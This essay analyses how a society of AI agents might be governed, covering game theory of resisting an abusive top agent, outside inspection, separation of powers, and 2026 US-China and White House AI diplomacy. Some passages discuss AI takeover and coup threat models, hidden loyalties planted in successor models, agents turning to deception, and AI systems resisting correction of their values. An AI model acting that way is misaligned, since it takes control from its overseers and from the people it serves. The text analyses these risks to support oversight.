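Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose each round leads to another with probability *δ*, and the districts agree to resist whenever the top agent wrongs either of them. If one ever fails to, neither will help the other again, and the top agent will take from both in every later round. If resisting costs 1, the north gives up 2 units by defending the coast, because it also loses the payment. If it doesn't defend the coast, it loses 6 units in every later round. Resisting is worthwhile if

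6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2

which means *δ* must be at least 1/4. A top agent that expects this resistance does best to leave both districts alone.

The agreement works only if the districts recognise the same acts as violations. If the coast considers a 20% cut theft and the north considers it a fair response to a storm, the coast will resist alone. So the districts need to agree on a test before any dispute, such as "The top agent may not cut one district's power by more than a tenth unless it cuts every district's equally." Chen and Ordeshook (1994) argue that negotiating such an agreement may be enough to make everyone expect the others to keep it. de Figueiredo also finds that a federal constitution can help the members police the centre by defining when they should act together. Every district must be able to see when the top agent has failed the test, even if another test would be fairer.

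### What happened in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested the game with 522 participants, counting those from an earlier experiment, in groups of one leader and two subordinates. In some groups the subordinates could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The table shows how often leaders took from a subordinate in the later rounds:

| | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
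| New groups in every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Under 45% |

When groups stayed together for only about eight rounds and could not exchange messages, repetition had even less effect, and leaders took from a subordinate 80% to 88% of the time.

Playing several rounds also helps the leader, who can remember who resisted. In nine of the games that lasted eight rounds, the subordinate who had been offered a share resisted alone in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader made that subordinate the next victim. When the researchers hid which subordinate had resisted, both resisted 24.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% otherwise.

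The subordinate who stood to gain from the leader's offer had the most influence on whether both subordinates resisted. If that subordinate didn't promise to resist, both resisted at most 4% of the time. If both promised, both resisted between 48% and 70% of the time, even though the promises weren't binding.

A society of agents could use both findings by letting the blocs vote secretly on whether the top has broken a rule, and discuss the question where the top can't listen. But people have good reason to worry about AI agents that talk in private. One compromise is to keep a record of these discussions that outside inspectors can read and the top can't.

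The experiment involved people playing for small sums, and only two of them had to cooperate, which would be harder for ten blocs. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui found the same rates of transgression and resistance when each player was a group, which makes the results somewhat more relevant to blocs. AI agents that are copies of each other might coordinate more easily, since each could predict what the others would do. But if they are also copies of the top agent, they may all think the top agent is right.

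### Four loyal blocs

The whole council is the top of the federation, but it may give one agent, its chair, the power to carry out decisions. If removing the chair takes the votes of 7 of the 10 blocs, the chair is safe as long as 4 blocs support it, however badly it treats the other 6.

With the payoffs of Weingast's game, the chair gains 3 units from each bloc it exploits and pays each loyal bloc 1 unit. A higher threshold for removal makes abuse more profitable:

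| Votes needed to remove the chair | Loyal blocs it needs | Blocs it can exploit | Its gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 26 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

A short term makes the chair easier to remove without changing the council's seven-vote rule. If the chair needs seven votes each month to stay in office, any four blocs can end its term. But four blocs can then also dismiss a good chair because they dislike one of its decisions, so the council needs a standing rule for who takes over.

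The six exploited blocs could also try to buy the seventh vote. Together they lose 36 units each round, so they can easily offer a loyal bloc more than the 1 unit it gets from the chair. But that bloc has to believe that they will pay once the chair has gone, and that the chair won't find out first.

These checks don't protect a minority from the council itself. If seven blocs agree to exploit the other three, they have enough votes to pass the policy and choose the chair who carries it out. The three can leave, or appeal to a court whose judges the seven don't control.

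### When the top appoints its own judges

In the hierarchy, the top agent appoints all ten managers. If it also appoints the judges who hear complaints about it, it can replace them whenever they rule against it. A rule that protects hospitals then lasts only as long as the top agent wants it to. In a study of seventeenth-century England, Douglass North and Weingast made the general point that the same rules work quite differently when a sovereign can easily revise them, as PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* explains.

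Judges need independence more than force. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law can work without a central enforcer if the members of a society punish offenders together. A court in the region would only have to announce that the top agent had broken a rule, and the managers could then stop obeying that agent. This resolves part of the opening dilemma, because the court doesn't have to be stronger than the top agent. But the managers have to be willing to act on the ruling, and the top agent chose them too.

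Subordinates can restrain a ruler even without a court. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models officials who fear punishment for illegal acts after the ruler loses power, and so put little effort into illegal orders. Suppose the best legal policy is worth 70 to the top agent, and an illegal policy would be worth 100 if the managers worked at full effort. If they put in only 60% of their effort, the illegal policy is worth 60, and the top agent does better to obey the law.

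The officials in this model also face a coordination problem, because one official who works slowly won't stop the policy if the others work hard. The restraint may be weaker still among AI agents, since a manager that the top agent can erase or retrain has more to fear from the top agent than from any later court. It will hold back only if its training makes it refuse illegal orders, or if somebody other than the top agent decides whether it continues to exist.

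### People outside the society

A person who needed a minute to approve each order would take almost 17 hours to approve 1,000. People can't supervise the region this way, but they can decide beforehand which installations lose power first, how much power the apex may cut without asking, and when its authority expires. Afterwards, they can study what the apex did and decide whether to keep it.

Random checks can reveal common violations but are likely to miss rare ones. If 5% of the apex's orders break a rule, an inspector who examines 100 orders at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one order in 1,000 breaks a rule, the chance is less than 10%, and that order may give the apex control of the switches. Inspectors should therefore check every order that changes who has power over whom, and sample the rest. The orders that change power should be few enough for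 people to read.

A federated design makes some inspection easier because the owners of each bloc have their own reasons to watch the head of their bloc, though perhaps no outsider can see the whole federation. In the centralised and hierarchical designs, an inspector can find all the decisions in one place, provided the top hasn't slanted the records in its own favour.

Outsiders must also be able to act on what they find. They need control over something the apex can't run without, such as its budget or its computers, and a tested way to keep services running without it. If they have never practised running the region without the apex, even for an evening, their right to switch it off may be of little use.

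### A few people in command of the apex

Human control has its own danger, since a small group may hold all of it. Carvalho argues that people who ask only whether humans can control AI neglect the older question of who controls those humans. Elites have always needed other people to work, fight and invent for them. If AI systems and robots did all this, elites would have less reason to keep schools and elections going. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

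*AI-enabled coups* summarises a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought on the most direct version of this danger. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. AI systems that obeyed only one person would remove this check. The danger is greatest in the military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

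The head of an AI project could also have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, until systems loyal to one person had spread throughout the government and army. If only a few people had access to the most capable AI, they would get better strategic advice than anyone trying to stop them.

An apex would make a seizure of power easier, because whoever controls it controls the society. The federation's seven-vote rule hinders plotters and outside attackers only if the bloc heads are really separate. If one company supplies the model for all ten, a single hidden loyalty in that model could give plotters the seven votes they need.

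Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of what they are doing, and security that stops insiders from tampering with their training. A powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but some, such as government oversight of a company, are outside any one person's control. Forethought also argues that powerful people have reason to agree on protections now, while none of them knows who would end up in charge.

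One reader replied that leaders may use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another answered that only one small group can win such a contest, so nearly everyone does better by preventing it. The first reader agreed but pointed out that some leaders don't see this. During the Cold War, for example, both superpowers supported dictators whose loyalty was doubtful.

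A more uncomfortable objection is that a coup by people might prevent a takeover by AI by ending the race to build ever more capable systems. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, a coup that prevented an AI takeover would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10%.

The objection assumes that a coup would remove the risk from AI. But a coup leader has to trust AI systems to seize power, and can't easily have people check them, since most people would oppose the plan. The coup may therefore give the systems a chance to take power themselves, or they might keep the leader in place only while he is useful. If they do give him the power, they were probably well behaved already, and without the coup probably nobody would have taken over. The objection is still a good reason to check whether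 each protection against coups also affects the risk from AI. An audit for hidden loyalties should reduce both risks.

In the discussion, one reader suggested giving AI systems good values of their own, so that they would refuse to help with a coup. Another objected that such systems might also resist people who wanted to correct those values, and would accept only systems that humans can adjust. But a few humans can misuse adjustable systems. A possible compromise is to let people adjust the apex only if several independent groups agree, although four blocs loyal to a bad apex could then protect it again.

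### Separating powers among agents

Constitutions often divide power among a legislature, an executive and courts. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes the same for societies of AI agents. He objects that in present systems one agent can plan a task, carry it out and judge its own work, which he calls a Logic Monopoly. His design has three independent branches:

- Legislation sets the terms of each task and the rules that agents must follow, and records them in contracts that software enforces.

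- Execution carries out the task within those limits, on protected hardware that can prove which program it is running.

- Adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step, and refers serious problems to a court that the members run jointly.

A permanent log lets others trace every decision, and agents that break the rules lose money they have deposited. Ruan also wants to assign overseers by function rather than by closeness to the agents they oversee, so that the two groups don't develop a shared interest.

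In the electricity region, the council could write the rules for power cuts, a dispatcher could issue the orders, and a third body could check them. Separating these jobs would help most in a hierarchy, where the top agent otherwise does all three.

Ruan illustrates the design by following a payment between companies in several countries from the client's request to its settlement. This case study is only on paper, so it can show how the parts are meant to fit together but not how well they would withstand a determined cheat. He also cites experiments with existing agents. In one benchmark, 84.3% of mixed attacks on agents succeeded, and in a simulated economy, 31.4% of agents turned to deception during crises although nothing explicitly rewarded it. These results support his account of the problem more than his proposed solution. His working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the foundation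 he works for has its own platform and digital token for running the design.

The most important assumption is that the branches are independent. If all three use copies of one model, the adjudicator may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. The branches might also cooperate against everyone else, and Ruan's separation of roles doesn't give them different interests by itself.

Checking also takes time. An adjudicator that reads one order per step would need 1,000 steps to approve a power cut for the whole region, so it would have to approve the plan in advance and examine the individual orders later. But some of those orders would be irreversible, and those are the ones Ruan most wants checked beforehand.

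The members must also accept the court's rulings. Ruan acknowledges that establishing when they would do so needs more theoretical work. In the region, acceptance would depend largely on who appoints the judges. If the seven blocs that write the rules also choose the dispatcher and the judges, the other three have little reason to trust any branch.

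## What each design needs to exist, and who would accept it

Before any apex could direct the electricity region, its 1,000 agents would need computing power, reliable ways to hand work to one another, a common format for messages, and some means of checking who is at the other end. The three designs need these in different forms:

| Requirement | Centralised | Hierarchical | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
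| Computing power | One owner's, enough to read every report | One owner's, divided among the layers | Each bloc's own |
| Delegation | One handover | Three handovers | Two handovers, plus the blocs' consent |
| Protocol for messages | The owner picks one | The owner picks one | The blocs have to agree on one |
| Verification | The owner inspects its own agents | The owner inspects its own agents | Blocs check agents they don't own |

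### Computing power and present scale

Suppose each worker sends the apex a 500-token report every minute (a token is a word or part of a word). The apex then has to read 720 million tokens a day. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. At those prices, a day's reading would have cost $14,400 in 2022 and about $29 in 2025. A model that people would trust to ration electricity costs more than the cheapest one available, but the price of reading is no longer a good argument against a single apex for a region this small.

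The apex of a larger society would have more to read. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI agents the world can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and the amount each agent needs falls to about a tenth. At that rate, a company that can run 1,000 agents now could run 625,000 in two years. If the apex read one report from each agent, the number of reports would grow 25-fold a year, but each would take a tenth of the computing power to read, so reading would take up the same share of the hardware as before. This assumes that companies use the efficiency gains to run more agents, but they may prefer to run more capable ones.

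The teams that have an apex today are much smaller than that. Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents at once under one root planner. Moltbook has far more agents, but none is in charge of the others.

A federation needs its computing power to be controlled by several parties. If all ten blocs rented their computers from one company, that company could shut down any bloc that displeased it, whatever the constitution said. Countries that rent computing power abroad already run this risk. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers over China's objections, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the key parts of chip production across democratic countries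 to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would also give a federation's blocs some independence.

### Protocols and verification

Agents with different owners can already exchange work. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much to a group's abilities as improvements in the agents themselves, because a skilled agent adds nothing to the group if the others can't find or instruct it.

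These protocols carry requests, which the receiver can refuse. A federation would have to add a voting procedure, and Castro and Liskov's would be enough. It would also have to persuade its members to pay for the change. Tomašev and colleagues point out that electricity and information technology lowered measured productivity while firms were reorganising to use them, and raised it only later. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if standards make it almost free, the agents' economy could become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

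Verification is the hardest requirement to meet. The coastal bloc could use protected hardware of the kind Ruan proposes to show the others that its head runs the model the bloc promised to use, but not how that model would behave in a shortage. Hendrycks warned that examining a model's internal workings may be unreliable, and Tomašev and colleagues note that modern agent systems are so complex that it is difficult to prove mathematically what they will do.

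Blocs need less if they check results, for example with a meter on the line into each district. This works for subjects where cheating is visible and the other blocs can respond in time. It wouldn't reveal a bloc head that behaves well for years and then votes with an attacker.

### Simon's watchmakers

In the essay where he described near-decomposability, Simon also explained why complex things tend to consist of simpler things that already work. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone, and when a watchmaker answers, the unfinished assembly he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten larger ones into a watch.

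Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part. Tempus then completes a watch with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 times in 100,000 attempts. Hora completes a subassembly with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies for each watch, but he loses at most a few minutes' work when he is interrupted. Counting the pieces he has to put back, he adds about 1,170 pieces per watch on average, while Tempus adds about 2.3 million.

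Hora's 111 subassemblies match the region's 100 supervisors, 10 managers and top agent. An engineer could get one supervisor and ten workers running, then start on the next group. If joining ten groups under a manager failed, all ten would still supply their customers. This makes the hierarchy and the federation easier to set up than the centralised design, especially the federation where the blocs already exist, as they would if ten companies each ran a district.

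The analogy makes the centralised design look harder to build than it is, though. A watch missing one of its 1,000 parts doesn't tell the time, but an apex with 999 workers is almost as useful as one with 1,000. The owner can connect workers one at a time, and a failed connection doesn't undo the others. Software is also easier to copy than a watch, so engineers need to build a good supervisor only once.

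Blocs, unlike watch parts, must also agree to be joined. If each of ten blocs independently agrees to join a federation with probability 0.9, there is only a 35% chance that all ten join, but a 99% chance that at least seven do. A federation is therefore much easier to found if it can start without all of them. The United States Constitution, for example, took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. But the stability that helps Hora can also keep a federation from forming, because a bloc that runs well by itself has less reason to join.

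Today, a hierarchy under one owner looks the easiest to build, and Cursor's tree of planners is a small working example. A centralised apex is feasible where the reports are simple enough for parallel readers to handle. A federation lacks a reliable way for blocs to verify each other's agents, and it also depends on the blocs reaching a bargain, which engineers can't do for them.

An apex might even form without anyone deciding to create one. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a network of specialised agents could acquire general intelligence gradually, or suddenly when a person or another program adds a much better orchestrator. If most agents came to depend on this orchestrator for work, its choices could bind them in practice, though none had granted it authority. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and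 for tight, persistent clusters in the network.

### Riker's federal bargain

In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker treated a federal constitution as a bargain between politicians. Those who offer it want to control more territory but can't or won't conquer it. Those who accept it give up some independence in return for protection from an outside threat or a share in what the larger union could gain. The American states in 1787, for instance, faced threats from Britain to the north and Spain to the south and west. Riker thought both sides' motives were necessary for a federation to form.

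Later cases suggest that he defined the threat too narrowly. Belgium became a federation in 1993 to hold its language communities together, although no other country was threatening to invade. For AI agents or their owners, the shared threat could be a blackout, a cyberattack or an agent nobody controls, and the shared gain could be cheaper power or access to a better model.

Even if both sides would gain from a bargain, they may not agree on how to divide the gain. Suppose two blocs are competing to build the most capable AI, and the winner gets all the benefit. There is a 20% chance that the competition ends in a disaster that leaves neither with anything, and a 5% chance if they work together. A bloc that expects to win with probability *w* gets 0.8*w* of the benefit on average by competing. If it cooperates for a share *s*, it gets 0.95*s*. It should therefore accept any share of at least

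*s* = 0.8*w*/0.95 ≈ 0.84*w*

| What the two blocs believe | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has an 80% chance of winning | 67% | 17% | 16% |
| The leader gives itself 90%, the follower gives itself 30% | 76% | 25% | Nothing |
| As in the first row, but the leader sees no danger | 80% | 17% | 3% |

An equal split fails in every row because the leader wants more than half. A council with one vote per bloc may fail for the same reason, since a bloc that is far ahead would give up more than the others. Weighted votes could attract that bloc but would make the council less useful to everyone else. Overconfidence on both sides can also prevent a bargain that would benefit both.

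### The Baruch Plan

The nearest historical precedent for an apex over a dangerous technology failed. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspections alone would not stop other countries from building them, because the same mines and plants served peaceful and military purposes. It proposed an international body that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work.

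Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His International Atomic Development Authority would control atomic materials from the mine onwards, license harmless uses and inspect every country. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

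The Soviet Union objected to this order of events. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, under an authority in which America's friends held most of the votes. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls, and that the veto remain. The Americans wouldn't disarm in return for a promise they couldn't check.

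On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted any plan acceptable to the other.

In the terms used for the electricity region, the authority would have been a centralised apex for one subject, set up by states that stayed independent in everything else. Both of Riker's conditions were arguably present, since everyone feared atomic war and the leading power had made an offer. But the parties could not find a sequence of steps that left neither side exposed partway through. A federation of AI blocs would face the same difficulty if one bloc had to reveal how its model works before the others did.

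AI would be harder to put under such an authority because a stolen model, unlike a uranium mine, can be copied, and because companies make money from AI, whereas nobody was selling atomic bombs. However, large data centres are at least as conspicuous as uranium plants. States later accepted a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear material but leaves its member states to own and run their plants.

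### One international AI project or several

Several researchers have proposed international projects to build advanced AI. Whoever builds the most capable systems will have a large say in what sits at the top of a society of agents, though an international project wouldn't automatically take that position itself.

The purest proposal for a single project is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Its advocates argue that a secure laboratory with no competitors could put safety first, and that the member states could share the benefits fairly.

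The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in the same year for a network of publicly funded laboratories in several countries. He worried that a single laboratory might lose control of its AI system, or that the people running the laboratory might use the system to seize power. If either happened, the other laboratories could develop defences. All the laboratories would follow common safety rules and share their research on protecting people from harmful AI.

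Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of Forethought, asked in 2024 whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. They were uncertain how a merger would affect the race with China and the security of the models. They leaned against it mainly because it would concentrate power, removing the checks that rival companies and their governments place on each other.

The choice depends mainly on whether it is easier to hold one project to account or to keep several from competing recklessly. A single project would suit a centralised or hierarchical apex, with a council of governments above it to appoint and dismiss the people in charge. Several projects would suit a federation if they had a council that could bind them, and a design with no apex if they did not. Bengio's case also depends on the laboratories making different mistakes. If they shared all their methods, a flaw in one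 system might also appear in the systems meant to defend against it.

One possible compromise is the structure of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, which Forethought's researchers have studied as a model for governing AGI. Its members jointly owned one satellite network and voted in proportion to their investment. The United States' share began at about 61% and fell as other countries joined. A leader in AI might accept such terms even if it would refuse an equal vote, but the other members would have to wait for real influence.

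They may not be able to wait long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people make them before AI speeds up technological progress, since a side that already holds decisive power has little reason to share it. The American states took 13 months from the opening of their constitutional convention to the ninth ratification. If the number of AI agents grew 25-fold a year, it would grow about 33-fold in the same period.

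### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to read the reports (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). There are no penalties for companies that don't take these steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and its text leaves open turning the steps into law.

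*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the companies also promised to meet regularly to set best practices. A federal council might conceivably grow out of these meetings. For now, no company has to adopt a practice it dislikes, and the auditors don't give any company the right to inspect another's agents, which is the right a federation would most need.

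After a meeting on 3 December, the White House added deadlines, saying that the companies would hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nvidia still took part, although Jensen Huang, who had signed for it, had resigned as its chief executive in November. The first deadlines will test the accord more seriously than his departure did.

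The accord lets a company organise its own agents under a single apex or a hierarchy, monitored by its board and auditors. It puts no apex above the companies. If Congress made the four steps law, regulators could enforce them, but they would supervise separate companies rather than decide what all the companies' agents do together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

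### The United States and China

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

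Trump has ruled out going much further. On the day of the White House accord, he rejected any joint AI venture with China because it would mean "giving away secrets" while the United States was ahead, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. At a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. His position excludes both a single worldwide project and a federation whose council could outvote the United States. An American company could still build its own apex, and the warning channel would be useful under any design.

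In 1946 the United States, then the leader in atomic weapons, proposed a common authority and the Soviet Union refused. The United States now leads in AI, and in 2026 it is the one refusing. Trump has also called fears about AI a "hoax", and a leader that sees no danger has little to gain from a bargain. In the example of the two competing blocs, such a leader wanted 80% of the benefit.

In July, President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Xi's position would allow a federation of national blocs with common standards, as long as people stayed in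 charge of it. But a country can follow shared standards without accepting a council that could overrule it, so it is unclear how much authority China would hand over.

The most definite result of the Shenzhen meeting was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described afterwards by Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would stop an AI apex of any design from commanding armed forces alone. But "involved" could mean that a general approves every strike, or only that the general approves a plan in the morning and lets the apex carry it out.

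Smaller countries have the most to gain from a council, because they have little chance of building the leading system themselves. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks, Daily Sabah reports. But Riker's bargain needs an offer from somebody with something to share. The United States and China have the most to share, and they still disagree about chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

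Voters could change what the American government is willing to accept. In a late September poll cited by MyJoyOnline, two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44% of the Trump supporters polled would prefer a pause in its development. In another poll, cited by Eastland, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who favour stricter guardrails. Such voters might welcome a council that can stop a dangerous company, or they might reject all three designs because each puts AI agents in charge of other AI agents.

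## What can go wrong while the arrangement is changing

A society of agents can acquire an apex in three ways. One party may outgrow the rest until they have to obey it, several parties may agree to merge, or an apex may form without anyone planning it. Any of these changes can do serious harm while it is happening, even if the final arrangement would have worked well.

### A rival that expects to weaken

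Suppose two blocs, the north and the coast, both want control of the region's electricity, which earns its holder 1 unit of income per period. If they fight for permanent control now, the coast has a 50% chance of winning. The north will soon have a much better AI model, which will reduce the coast's chance to 20%. A fight costs each side 0.1 units in every period from then on. Both sides value income in the next period at 0.9 times the same income now, so a steady 1 unit per period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

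If the coast fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, which is worth 4.0. If it waits, the north might give it everything in the current period to keep the peace. But the north could later get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period by fighting, so it won't settle for less, and at most 0.3 is left for the coast. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.7

and the coast fights. Both sides lose by this. An equal split in every period would be worth 5.0 to each, while the fight is worth only 4.0 to each.

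The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The north would gladly promise the coast half, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The coast fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though neither side misunderstands the other and the coast may not expect an attack.

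Fearon's own model is harsher than this example, because the stronger side dictates the terms. The coast would then get only 0.1 per period after the shift, and waiting would be worth 1.9. In his model, the weakening side attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *δ* is the discount factor, and *c* is the weakening side's cost of fighting, expressed as a one-off amount. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. A cost of 0.1 in every period equals a one-off cost of 1, so the right-hand side is only 0.01.

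Peace is even harder to keep when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose the first attacker wins 65% of the time. Each side can expect 0.55 per period from a surprise attack, so neither will keep the peace for less. Together they need 1.10, which is more than the whole. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes both situations to large, rapid shifts in power. Here the shift occurs because a side that holds back gives the other the chance to attack first.

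The historical evidence is less clear than the arithmetic. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans later. But Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to states that are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other countries can usually punish a state that breaks a treaty, for instance by trading less with it, but they couldn't do much to a state with a decisive lead. The post gives a more than 50% chance that a state which builds superintelligence alone would gain such a lead, a personal judgement with no calculation behind it.

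### What would make waiting safe

A slower shift in power can be enough to prevent the fight. If the coast's chance of winning fell to 35% in the next period and reached 20% only in the one after, the north could give the coast everything for two periods. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33 to the coast, more than fighting. A temporary limit on new computing power might therefore keep the peace even if the north ended up just as strong.

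Verification helps when two sides disagree about their strength, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself, since both sides in the example already know all the numbers. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff rated his chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining its war plans might have ruined those plans. AI makes such errors likely, because satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which models it runs. More openness could also backfire by revealing that a rival is further ahead than anyone feared.

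The surest remedy is a share that the stronger side can't take back. If the coast were guaranteed 0.45 per period, the deal would be worth 4.5 to the coast and 5.5 to the north. A contract can't provide this guarantee if no court can enforce it against the north, but a power station that the coast controls might.

Chadefaux generalises this idea in *Bargaining over power* (2011). He asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength, and proves that in a simple two-period model war never happens if the two sides can trade the sources of their power freely. Suppose the north hands over enough computers to keep the coast's later chance of winning at 30%. The coast could then get up to 0.4 per period after the shift, and waiting would be worth up to 4.6. States have made bargains of this kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and involved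 destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones.

Chadefaux also describes when such bargains fail, and several of the conditions they depend on are hard to meet with AI. Some sources of power can't be handed over in small pieces. The north can give up one computer at a time, but it either gives the coast a copy of its model or it doesn't, and access that the north can cut off leaves the coast no stronger. Computing power also earns money, so giving it up means losing income as well as strength. If the rising side cares less about the future than the other side, it may refuse to make a large enough concession today. Bargains can also fail when more than two parties are involved, and the region has ten blocs.

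*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. This would be a strong guarantee, but rival countries would have to verify how the system behaves and be sure that the country that owns it couldn't retrain it.

### Handing over authority in a merger

Blocs that merge under a federal agreement avoid the fight, but they still have to carry the agreement out. For a time, the old authorities have given up control and nobody knows whether the new one works. Suppose ten blocs give their council control of the power lines between districts at midnight. At five past, a line fails and the council doesn't respond. If the northern control room keeps to the agreement, nobody acts, but if it steps in and the council then recovers, the line may receive contradictory orders. The checks against attackers, or against a few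 people who want to seize power, would also be weakest during this period.

The blocs can reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand who acts if the council is silent, and for how long. They could also number every handover and program each switch to obey only the authority that holds the latest number. The northern control room could then take the line back under a new number, and the switch would ignore any late order from the council.

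A staged transfer gives the blocs time to find faults. Suppose the council's software has a fault that appears on one evening in ten. A trial in a single district over 20 evenings has an 88% chance of revealing it, and a failure there would affect 100 installations instead of 1,000. But the trial can't reveal faults that arise only when all ten districts are connected. A long transition also prolongs confusion about who is in charge, because some districts answer to the council while others don't.

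Stages also make the shift in power more gradual. Fearon notes that when parties bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory, war is possible only if the smallest piece they can transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. The blocs could hand over battery reserves first and repair schedules next. Control of the lines between districts is harder to divide, because whoever has it can cut off any district that resists.

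A bloc may refuse even a small first step if it expects the others to use that step to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. The Soviet Union then invaded. A stage is therefore safer if it doesn't weaken any bloc's ability to refuse the next stage.

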